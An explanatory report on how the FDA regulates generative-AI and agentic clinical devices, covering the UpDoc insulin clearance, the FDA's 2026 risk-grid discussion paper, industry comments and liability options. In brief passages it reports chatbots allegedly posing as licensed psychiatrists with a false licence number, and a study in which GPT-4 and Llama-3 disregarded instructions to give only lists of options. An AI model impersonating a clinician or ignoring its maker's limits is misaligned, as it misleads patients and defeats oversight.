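The press release describes a broader product than FDA's documents do. In its example, UpDoc detects that a patient's glucose is drifting, adjusts the insulin within limits the physician approved, triggers a follow-up test and records everything in the hospital's system. The clearance covers the insulin instructions, some related safety messages and data collection. It does not mention ordering tests. That function may not need clearance, but a hospital should not assume that FDA has assessed everything the company sells under the UpDoc name.

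We can therefore learn little from the clearance about an agent that chooses its own steps. UpDoc does not select a guideline, decide which tool to call or pick a drug, so FDA did not have to judge whether a language model does those things well. The law firm Steptoe, in *The Weekly Inference*, attributes the clearance to keeping the model away from the decisions, and expects later companies to give the model a little more responsibility with each product. McGuireWoods is also cautious about the precedent in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, noting that future clearances will depend on what each product does.

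If the cisplatin agent failed to qualify for the exemption, its maker might still be able to market it under the drug dose calculator type. UpDoc would be a poor comparison, since it adjusts a drug repeatedly according to the patient's response. Innolitics notes that the same regulation covers software that estimates, from a few samples, how a patient's body handles a drug. That software may be a closer comparison.

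### Whether FDA has authorised a generative AI device

In September 2026, nine months after the clearance, MedTech Dive wrote that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A Department of Health and Human Services spokesperson told the publication that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that was "generative AI-enabled". The article quotes UpDoc's chief executive but doesn't mention that UpDoc had announced the opposite.

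In June, Innolitics was unsure whether the announcement referred to the December clearance or a newer one. Steptoe and McGuireWoods connect it to the December clearance. The conflict remains either way, because a newer clearance would also have come before September.

FDA's definition of a generative AI device is a better explanation. In a paper for its digital health advisory committee, FDA used "GenAI-enabled device" for a device to which generative methods or models are "integral". FDA could reasonably decide that a model that records readings and reads out a dose is not integral to a dose calculator. The spokesperson must have been using a narrow definition like this, because *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (2025), a review of 1,016 authorisations, had already found over 100 devices that use AI to generate data, though none involved a language model.

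Two facts weaken this reading. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA's August 2026 discussion paper counts models that generate text as generative AI. The company's summary also lists voice and chat among the key differences between UpDoc and d-Nav, although patients can enter the same data by keypad.

The public record may have contributed to the confusion. Neither the decision summary nor the company's summary contains the words "language model" or "generative AI". They refer to an "Agent" and to "conversational data collection". FDA finds devices for its AI list partly by searching such documents for AI terms, and in 2025 it was still exploring ways to tag products that contain language models. An official who relied on a similar search could have overlooked UpDoc. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*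 advises readers to check other sources when a product is missing from the list.

It can therefore be true both that UpDoc sells a cleared app containing a language model and that FDA does not count the app as a generative AI device. The definition seems the more likely reason, though FDA has not publicly explained the discrepancy. Either way, there is no public evidence that FDA measured how well the language model performs, which is what the maker of a planning agent would most want from a precedent.

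### The other parts of the chain

The FDA has cleared products that each resemble one step of the worked case. They differ in how much a person can check before the output affects a patient.

| Product | What it produces | Who can check it, and when | FDA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limbus Contour | Outlines on a scan, for radiotherapy | Clinician, against the scan | Cleared |
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Marks on suspected abnormalities | Radiologist, against the image | Cleared, September 2026 |
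| UpDoc | Insulin instructions | Clinician sets the rules first | Cleared, December 2025 |
| SmartAdjust | Automatic changes in insulin delivery | Nobody approves each change | Cleared, later extended to type 2 diabetes |
| Harrison.ai's reporting software | A draft radiology report | Radiologist, against the image | Breakthrough designation only |

Innolitics lists Limbus Contour among the products it has helped through FDA. The obvious test of such a program is to compare its outlines with experts' outlines, usually by Dice score. That is a fair test of step 2, but with the parotid outline that scored 0.89, a dose above the limit still went undetected. To show that the outlines are safe to use without correction, a test would have to run the optimiser on them and measure the resulting dose to the true organs.

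Physicists can check an optimiser's dose calculation very precisely against measurements. But if a manufacturer uses a language model to connect a cleared optimiser to a cleared contouring program, neither clearance provides evidence about that connection.

FDA has cleared a chest X-ray detector built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes software that detects and locates suspected abnormalities. The kind of output matters more here than the kind of model. A mark on the image shows the radiologist where to look, and she can dismiss it in seconds if nothing is there, but she may miss an abnormality the software didn't mark.

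A drafted report is closer to the agent's finished plan, because a doctor reads and signs it. In late November, FDA gave a breakthrough device designation to software for drafting radiology reports, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). MedTech Dive names two similar features for chest X-rays, from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, and a tool from Modella AI that analyses pathology images with clinical data. A breakthrough designation gives the maker more contact with FDA during development but does not permit sales. It indicates that FDA is treating this software as a device even though a radiologist will review each draft.

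Insulin products go furthest in removing the reviewer. FDA extended the use of SmartAdjust, which automatically controls insulin delivery, from type 1 to type 2 diabetes. HIT Consultant reports that FDA cleared Glooko's cloud software for calculating intravenous insulin doses for hospital patients in 2026. Insulin dosing suits automation because a sensor or blood test soon shows whether the last dose was wrong, and the next one can correct it. Spinal cord damage allows no such correction because it may appear months after the last treatment session.

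The evidence behind cleared products can also be thin. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* reports a study of 1,357 AI devices listed by the FDA in December 2025, which found that makers had tested only three for their effect on patients' health. The researchers blamed substantial equivalence for letting gaps in evidence pass along "chains of predicate devices". Improving patients' health is a demanding standard for a contouring program, which can be useful just by saving an hour. But the point about chains is still a good one, because if the first insulin calculator never had a trial, every later calculator can cite it without having a trial either.

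### Products that FDA has not reviewed

Most companies with clinical language models have tried to stay out of FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". These tools handle administrative work or follow established guidelines. Levy Friedman said nobody wants to be "the guinea pig", and companies are waiting for FDA to say what it will require of more ambitious tools.

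Makers give different reasons for staying outside FDA review. In 2024 Dexcom, which sells glucose sensors, added a generative feature to its over-the-counter products that offers personal wellness advice, and said the feature needed no premarket submission. That claim relies on the feature's wellness purpose rather than on the independent-review test. The maker of a tool for doctors would more naturally claim that it is non-device clinical decision support. Such tools are hard to count because exempt makers do not register them.

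ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI unveiled on 7 January 2026, is a harder case. Because it is for consumers, it cannot use an exemption for advice to professionals, and its status depends on whether OpenAI intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile (2026) argue in *AI in Medicine* that its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms, which would make it an unregulated medical device, and that FDA should be obliged to step in. McCarty (2026) suggests in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that professional use could draw FDA's attention to the company. If doctors started using it, OpenAI could try to meet Criterion 4, but it would first have to design the product for them.

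Warnings are becoming a weaker argument for the makers because generative AI models now rarely include them in their answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) tested models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. Language models included a medical disclaimer in 26.3 per cent of answers in 2022 and 0.97 per cent in 2025. For models that read images, the share fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. A company can still put a warning in its terms of use, but few people will read it there, and a warning alone would not satisfy Criterion 4.

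Some critics think that no language model can meet the criterion. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, a paper on legal liability, argues that the true basis of a model's answer is a probability distribution over words, which no clinician can inspect, and that the reasons the model gives are just more output. The paper also points to citations that are invented or don't support the claim. The first objection goes too far if "basis" means the grounds for a recommendation, and an FDA official said in March that a function using a language model may meet the criterion. How often citations fail depends on the product, and its maker can measure it.

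FDA has mostly not acted against the consumer products, but others have. Steptoe reports that Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May for practising medicine without authorisation, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid licence number. About a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT's role in suicides and other mental health harms are now before one court in San Francisco. Illinois and Rhode Island have banned therapy by AI. None of these disputes tests clinician review, because no clinician reviewed the software's output before it reached the user.

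FDA has also deliberately allowed some generative products into use. Its TEMPO pilot exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real patients. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Participants must give FDA some data, unlike makers of products that are exempt outside the pilot.

### Telling a model to stay exempt

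The maker of the cisplatin agent might try to keep it exempt with an instruction such as "list options, do not give a single directive". Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested this approach in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2025. They played a clinician, describing a patient to GPT-4 or Llama-3, asking for advice, and asking again as the patient's condition changed. They gave the models one or several examples of answers that would count as non-device support under FDA's guidance. They ran each combination five times.

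In an interview with Penn LDI, Weissman said both models still gave advice that would qualify them as devices across a broad range of clinical settings. They did this most often in emergencies. In a case of probable cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. They also recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which takes a trained clinician.

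The study used FDA's 2022 guidance. Under the 2026 version, FDA would choose not to regulate some of the single answers, but the emergency answers would still fail Criterion 4. Weissman also objected to the standard itself, saying it is unclear what counts as a "time-critical emergency" or as understanding the basis of a recommendation.

Device-like output does not automatically make a model a device, because legal status depends on what the maker intends. But a company that knows its product regularly gives single directives would have trouble claiming that it intended only lists. The study is more useful as a warning about relying on prompt instructions, which a model may not follow every time.

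Both models are now old, and newer ones follow instructions better. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with them. A maker could run its own by giving the cisplatin agent several hundred cases, some urgent, and counting how often it offered only one dose. It could also take the decision away from the model, as UpDoc did. Ordinary software would block anything other than two regimens with their sources.

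### When people were the safeguard

Planning software injured patients long before it included language models. One of the best-documented accidents happened at Panama's national cancer institute between August 2000 and March 2001. The planning program limited the number of shielding blocks, the pieces of metal that protect healthy tissue from the radiation beam. Staff who needed more found that they could enter several blocks as if they were one. When they entered the combined outline in a particular way, the program gave no warning and calculated treatment times up to about twice as long as they should have been.

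The clinic did not check the times by hand. Investigators from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that 28 patients had received too much radiation, and concluded by mid-2001 that at least five had probably died of it.

A simple manual calculation would have caught the error, because it would not have used the program's description of the blocks. Studying the program's output for longer might not have caught it, and an oncologist reviewing a dose based on an old creatinine result would have the same problem. The accident also shows how a wrong input can affect one patient after another when a clinic repeats the same procedure. An agent that misreads a particular laboratory format would repeat the error at every hospital that uses the format.

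The Panama program made no decisions of its own, and people came up with the unusual way of entering the blocks. The accident therefore cannot show whether an agent would make more or fewer errors than they did. It also cannot show how often review works, because investigations start after a failure. When a physicist notices an odd treatment time and corrects it, there is usually no record for investigators to count.

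## What regulators, doctors and industry propose

FDA is considering a way to assess generative AI devices, including agents, by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. It set out the idea on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. FDA says the paper proposes no policy change and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

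The paper also leaves open which generative AI functions are devices, as the law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA acknowledges that "some or all" of the functions now used in health care may fall outside its focus, and that some agents may be devices while others are not. The maker of the cisplatin agent therefore still has to consult the January 2026 guidance on decision support. The paper's new ideas matter more to the maker of the radiotherapy agent, which is already a device.

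### Where the agent falls on FDA's grid

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, describes the two axes of FDA's proposed grid. The first is how independently a function acts. It ranges from non-directive information (such as a cardiovascular risk score), through information that directs an action (such as advice to seek emergency care) and action under a clinician's supervision, to fully autonomous action. The second is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

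Risk depends on both how much the software does by itself and how serious the treatment decision is. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low-risk, while advice on adjusting long-acting insulin is high-risk even though a person still has to act on it. Software that prescribed antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat would be less risky than software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself. FDA could ask for more evidence as risk rises, but Covington notes that the agency has not said how much, or how the grid of these two factors relates to the three device classes.

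FDA's examples suggest the following places for different versions of the agent in the worked case, assuming that each version is a device.

| Version of the agent | How independently it acts | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Lists two cisplatin regimens with sources | Non-directive, unless it steers the oncologist to one | Severe |
| Gives one cisplatin dose | Directs an action | Severe |
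| Produces the full plan for approval | Directs an action, or acts under supervision if her approval sends the plan to the treatment machine | Severe |
| Changes the plan between sessions without approval | Autonomous | Severe |

The full agent is therefore close to the high-risk corner. The oncologist's approval keeps it out of the autonomous category, but a wrong plan that she approves harms the patient just as severely.

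FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the risk. A maker would also find it harder to pass off a single recommendation as a list. FDA suggests that products for patients may rank higher on the consequences axis because patients cannot check the output. The same reasoning should apply to clinicians when they cannot check it either. If the screen shows a creatinine of 1.0 without a date, an oncologist is hardly more able than her patient to tell that the result is old. FDA could reasonably rate a plan as riskier when its maker hides the intermediate results.

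### Testing an agent like a trainee doctor

For testing before sale, FDA drew on how physicians are trained and evaluated. Nobody tests a doctor on every case she might see, and FDA reasons that nobody can test a device with open-ended inputs on every case either. The maker would first run a large set of non-clinical tests, called benchmarking, and then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice. FDA lists ten elements for benchmarking, and which ones apply would depend on the product's use and risk. The last column of the table below gives a possible test of each element for the planning agent.

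| Element | What FDA wants to examine | Possible test for the planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Escalating too little or too much | No plan can meet the spinal cord limit |
| Staying within scope | Manipulation, drift, refusing too often | A request to plan a type of cancer it does not cover |
| Uncertainty | False confidence on contested or outdated information | Two kidney formulas disagree about cisplatin |
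| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions | A patient with hearing loss |
| Gathering information | Completeness, follow-up questions, stopping too soon | A newer creatinine result elsewhere in the record |
| Calculation | Doses by weight and kidney function, units, implausible values | A height in inches in a field for centimetres |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy, automation bias | An oncologist reviews a plan with a planted error |
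| Reliability | Repeated runs, rewording, order of inputs | Ten plans for the same patient |
| Subgroups | Differences by demographics, dialect or literacy | Contour errors in men and women |
| Agentic conduct | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors, human checkpoints before irreversible actions | A parotid outline with a piece missing |

The FDA would have makers test the finished product as they intend to deploy it, not just the language model. This is the approach's best feature for agents that plan treatment in a chain of steps, because no published trial has tested the whole chain from raw record to finished plan.

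The effect of the agentic element would depend on what the tests cover and when the checkpoints occur. Tests of tool errors should include wrong results that look normal, such as the faulty parotid outline, as well as timeouts. In the worked case, the first irreversible action is the first radiation session or cisplatin infusion, so the maker could satisfy the wording with the one approval it already asks for. A checkpoint right after contouring would be more useful, although nothing irreversible happens there.

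In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, objects to general "competency" as a concept. It wants FDA to test specific tasks, such as identifying treatment options or "responding appropriately as new information emerges". FDA's ten elements already partly meet this request. But the objection is sound, because a high score for clinical knowledge would not show that an agent looks for a patient's latest creatinine result.

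After benchmarking comes clinical confirmation. FDA describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigour:

1. Testing on past patients' data.
2. Shadow deployment, in which the device runs during normal care but nobody treating the patient sees its output.
3. Sessions with actors who play patients.
4. Clinicians' judgement of the device's work on real cases.
5. A prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, which FDA might not require for every device.

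Shadow deployment would suit the radiotherapy agent, but it would not show whether an oncologist catches the agent's errors, because she would not see its output. The maker would need a separate experiment to test that.

Many cases have no single right treatment plan. For outputs like these, FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. But in radiotherapy, an agent could match the median clinician on average and still make a few much worse mistakes. FDA would also allow a language model to judge the results, under the same expectations of independence as a human judge. FDA asks how large these studies should be. About 300 plans in a row without a serious error would show a serious-error rate below 1 in 100, but showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 plans.

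### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device in return for more monitoring once it is on the market. The maker could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for changes in performance. FDA asks whether other AI agents could do some of the supervision.

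Innolitics proposed this trade at an FDA hearing in November 2024 and supports it strongly. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a product on one group of patients, and that a small company has to pay for the study before earning any revenue. It also argues that monitoring can find failures nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to companies that would benefit from the trade.

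The case for the trade is weaker when the first mistake can do permanent harm. Suppose reviewers check a random sample of plans after treatment has begun. On average, the number of flawed plans that reach patients by the time the reviewers catch one is

1 ÷ (share of plans reviewed × share of errors the reviewers catch)

If reviewers check 5 per cent of plans and catch 60 per cent of the errors in them, the first error they catch will be, on average, in about the 33rd flawed plan (1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.6)). This average is the same however common errors are, though rarer errors take longer to find. Reviewing every plan for the first few hundred patients would bring it below two. Later detection is easier to accept for insulin than for radiation to the spinal cord.

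Relaxing premarket testing in return for monitoring also requires makers to accept the monitoring. The hospital association wrote to FDA in December 2025 during an earlier consultation on how AI devices perform in practice (*AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). According to the trade magazine 24x7, it argued that gaps remain in monitoring and that adverse event reports should capture problems such as unstable algorithms. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" and favoured existing quality rules. If FDA relaxed premarket testing first and industry then resisted the monitoring, patients would have less protection than they do now.

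Makers of agents often rent the language model from another company, which creates a further difficulty. FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and a commitment to announce updates. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), compares this to a gel capsule manufacturer telling FDA what is in its capsules without telling the drug company that uses them.

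Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. The commitment to announce updates would probably be the most valuable part for the planning agent, since a new model may choose different tools. FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". An oncologist would not directly benefit from the file, because it is confidential and describes the model in general.

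### The responses to FDA

The consultation closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. They came from patients, care providers and device companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The Chamber and care providers disagree about the role of the human reviewer, which bears directly on Criterion 4. The Chamber wants FDA to consider the whole path from output to treatment, "including the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer in that pathway". A maker could then claim a lower risk because an oncologist approves each plan. Care providers are less willing to take on that role. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for their products' safety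 and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

Both sides have a stake in who is held responsible, but the evidence on plan review favours the providers. The physicists who reviewed mock charts usually caught a mismatch between planned and prescribed dose, but none noticed a plan based on the wrong scan, so having a qualified reviewer does not ensure that an error is caught. The FDA could give makers credit for human review only for the kinds of error that reviewers have been shown to catch in an experiment.

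Doctors do not want to give up oversight. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based regulation. *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an earlier statement to a Senate committee in which the AMA urged lawmakers to prioritise physician oversight and said doctors should take part at every stage from design to clinical use. This is compatible with the providers' position, because an oncologist can insist on the power to reject a plan without accepting the blame for an error that the maker hid from her.

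To separate devices from non-device CDS, the Chamber asks FDA to apply the exclusions in section 520(o) before it places any software function on the risk grid. It adds that neither the use of generative AI nor the clinical setting should by itself decide whether a function is a device. Applying the exclusions first follows the statute, since FDA cannot use a risk grid to regulate software that Congress has exempted.

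The Chamber also warns that if small differences in description lead to very different duties, "manufacturers may design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". This is a good argument for a gradual scale of duties, but it applies even more strongly to the exemption the Chamber wants to preserve. The cisplatin agent's maker can go from full device duties to none by adding a second regimen to the screen and explaining both well.

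The FDA intends to use the responses to inform future guidance, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. In early November, Reuters reported that the agency still planned to develop a policy. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, it set policy through decisions on individual products, authorising its first change control plans in 2020.

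### Clarifying the test or regulating the whole agent

The FDA could keep the independent-review test and explain what the test requires of an agent. The agency revised its decision-support guidance in January 2026 and could do so again without Congress. It could advise makers to date every input, show newer results beside the ones the agent used, and explain the basis for each choice separately when a plan's steps depend on one another. It could also describe a usability test with planted errors, so that makers would know how often clinicians catch mistakes. Clinicians would still be the main safeguard, but they would have better material to review.

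The statute limits what clearer advice from FDA could achieve. Criterion 4 depends on what the maker intends, so FDA would struggle to make a minimum detection rate a condition of the exemption. Clearer advice would not change the status of the radiotherapy agent, which fails Criterion 1. Makers of exempt products would still have no duty to report injuries.

Another option is to regulate the orchestrating layer as a device, even if each tool it calls is exempt or already cleared. This layer is the language model and surrounding software that choose the tools and pass results between them. Device status would make someone responsible for testing the handovers between tools, which the tools' separate clearances do not cover. The maker could add automatic checks at each handover, so catching errors between steps would no longer depend on the oncologist alone.

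But the layer is hard to define. A hospital might use one language model to book scans, draft letters and plan cisplatin treatment, and only the planning has a medical purpose. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), FDA acknowledged that when a model can handle many tasks, the limits of its intended use can be hard to confirm, which complicates the choice of risk class. If the agent met all four criteria, FDA would also need a change in the law to regulate it, or an order ending the exemption on the grounds that serious harm was likely.

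### Licensing agents and adapting device law

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a licensing framework in *JAMA* in 2026, and Innolitics lists it among the sources FDA cites for its competency approach. Licensing suits an agent with a wide range of tasks better than clearance for one fixed function. Under such a scheme, a person could check every step at first and later let the agent do some steps alone, as with a junior doctor. The agent might be allowed to outline the parotid glands without review long before it could set a prescription. Periodic supervision and the power to suspend the licence would then replace approval of each result.

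The comparison with doctors fails in two ways. An agent that passes an exam may not be the same a month later, because its developer can replace its language model overnight. An agent's blind spot would also affect patients at every hospital that uses it, while a doctor's affects only her own patients. Regulators would therefore have to retest an agent after each major update and be able to suspend it everywhere at once.

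It is also unclear who would issue the licence, because US states license doctors while FDA regulates devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work and expect confusion between regulators. A chatbot from the company Doctronic already handles prescription renewals, according to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, an article by clinical safety researchers that warns medicine is unprepared for tools that operate autonomously.

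Device law could instead change to suit agents, an approach associated with an article by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025), which FDA also cites. Makers would still have to report injuries and maintain quality systems, and regulators could add tests of the whole chain and control updates more closely. Some change is clearly needed, because a self-updating system "cleared today may behave materially differently within months", according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026). The clinician's review would become one of several controls, and the maker would have to show how much that review adds.

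People disagree about whether this needs new law. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that, after FDA's 2024 advisory meeting, AdvaMed said the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market. FDA's own paper leaves the question of legal authority open. Flexible rules could also leave an agent in wide use for years without a proper trial if FDA lets makers postpone evidence until after sale and then accepts each update because the last version seemed safe.

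### Hospitals and liability

The remaining option is to rely on the hospitals that use agents and on the courts. A hospital knows its own scanners, laboratory formats and patients, and can find problems that a national test would miss. An earlier article, *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, argued that repeated local monitoring of products already on the market should be central to health AI.

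A hospital committee could set which guideline edition and kidney formula the planning agent uses, test the agent on past patients, and occasionally send reviewers a plan with a planted error. A physicist and a pharmacist could share the review with the oncologist. Large cancer centres may have the staff for this, but a small clinic might have only one physicist, who already has a full list of plans to check. Patients' protection would then depend on where they went for treatment.

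The threat of a lawsuit gives makers and hospitals a reason to prevent errors, but a lawsuit can only follow an injury, and it works only if someone can trace the cause. Tracing the cause is difficult when spinal cord damage appears long after treatment and the agent's logs may be gone. Blame may also fall on the wrong person. Managed Healthcare Executive notes that physicians still answer to licensing boards when AI is involved, even though a recommendation can omit essential context, such as kidney failure in a patient with sepsis.

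A fairer rule would divide responsibility by what each party could have seen or changed. The oncologist would answer for approving an outline without looking at the scan, and the hospital for giving her forty plans to approve in an afternoon. The maker would answer for a screen that showed an old creatinine result without its date.
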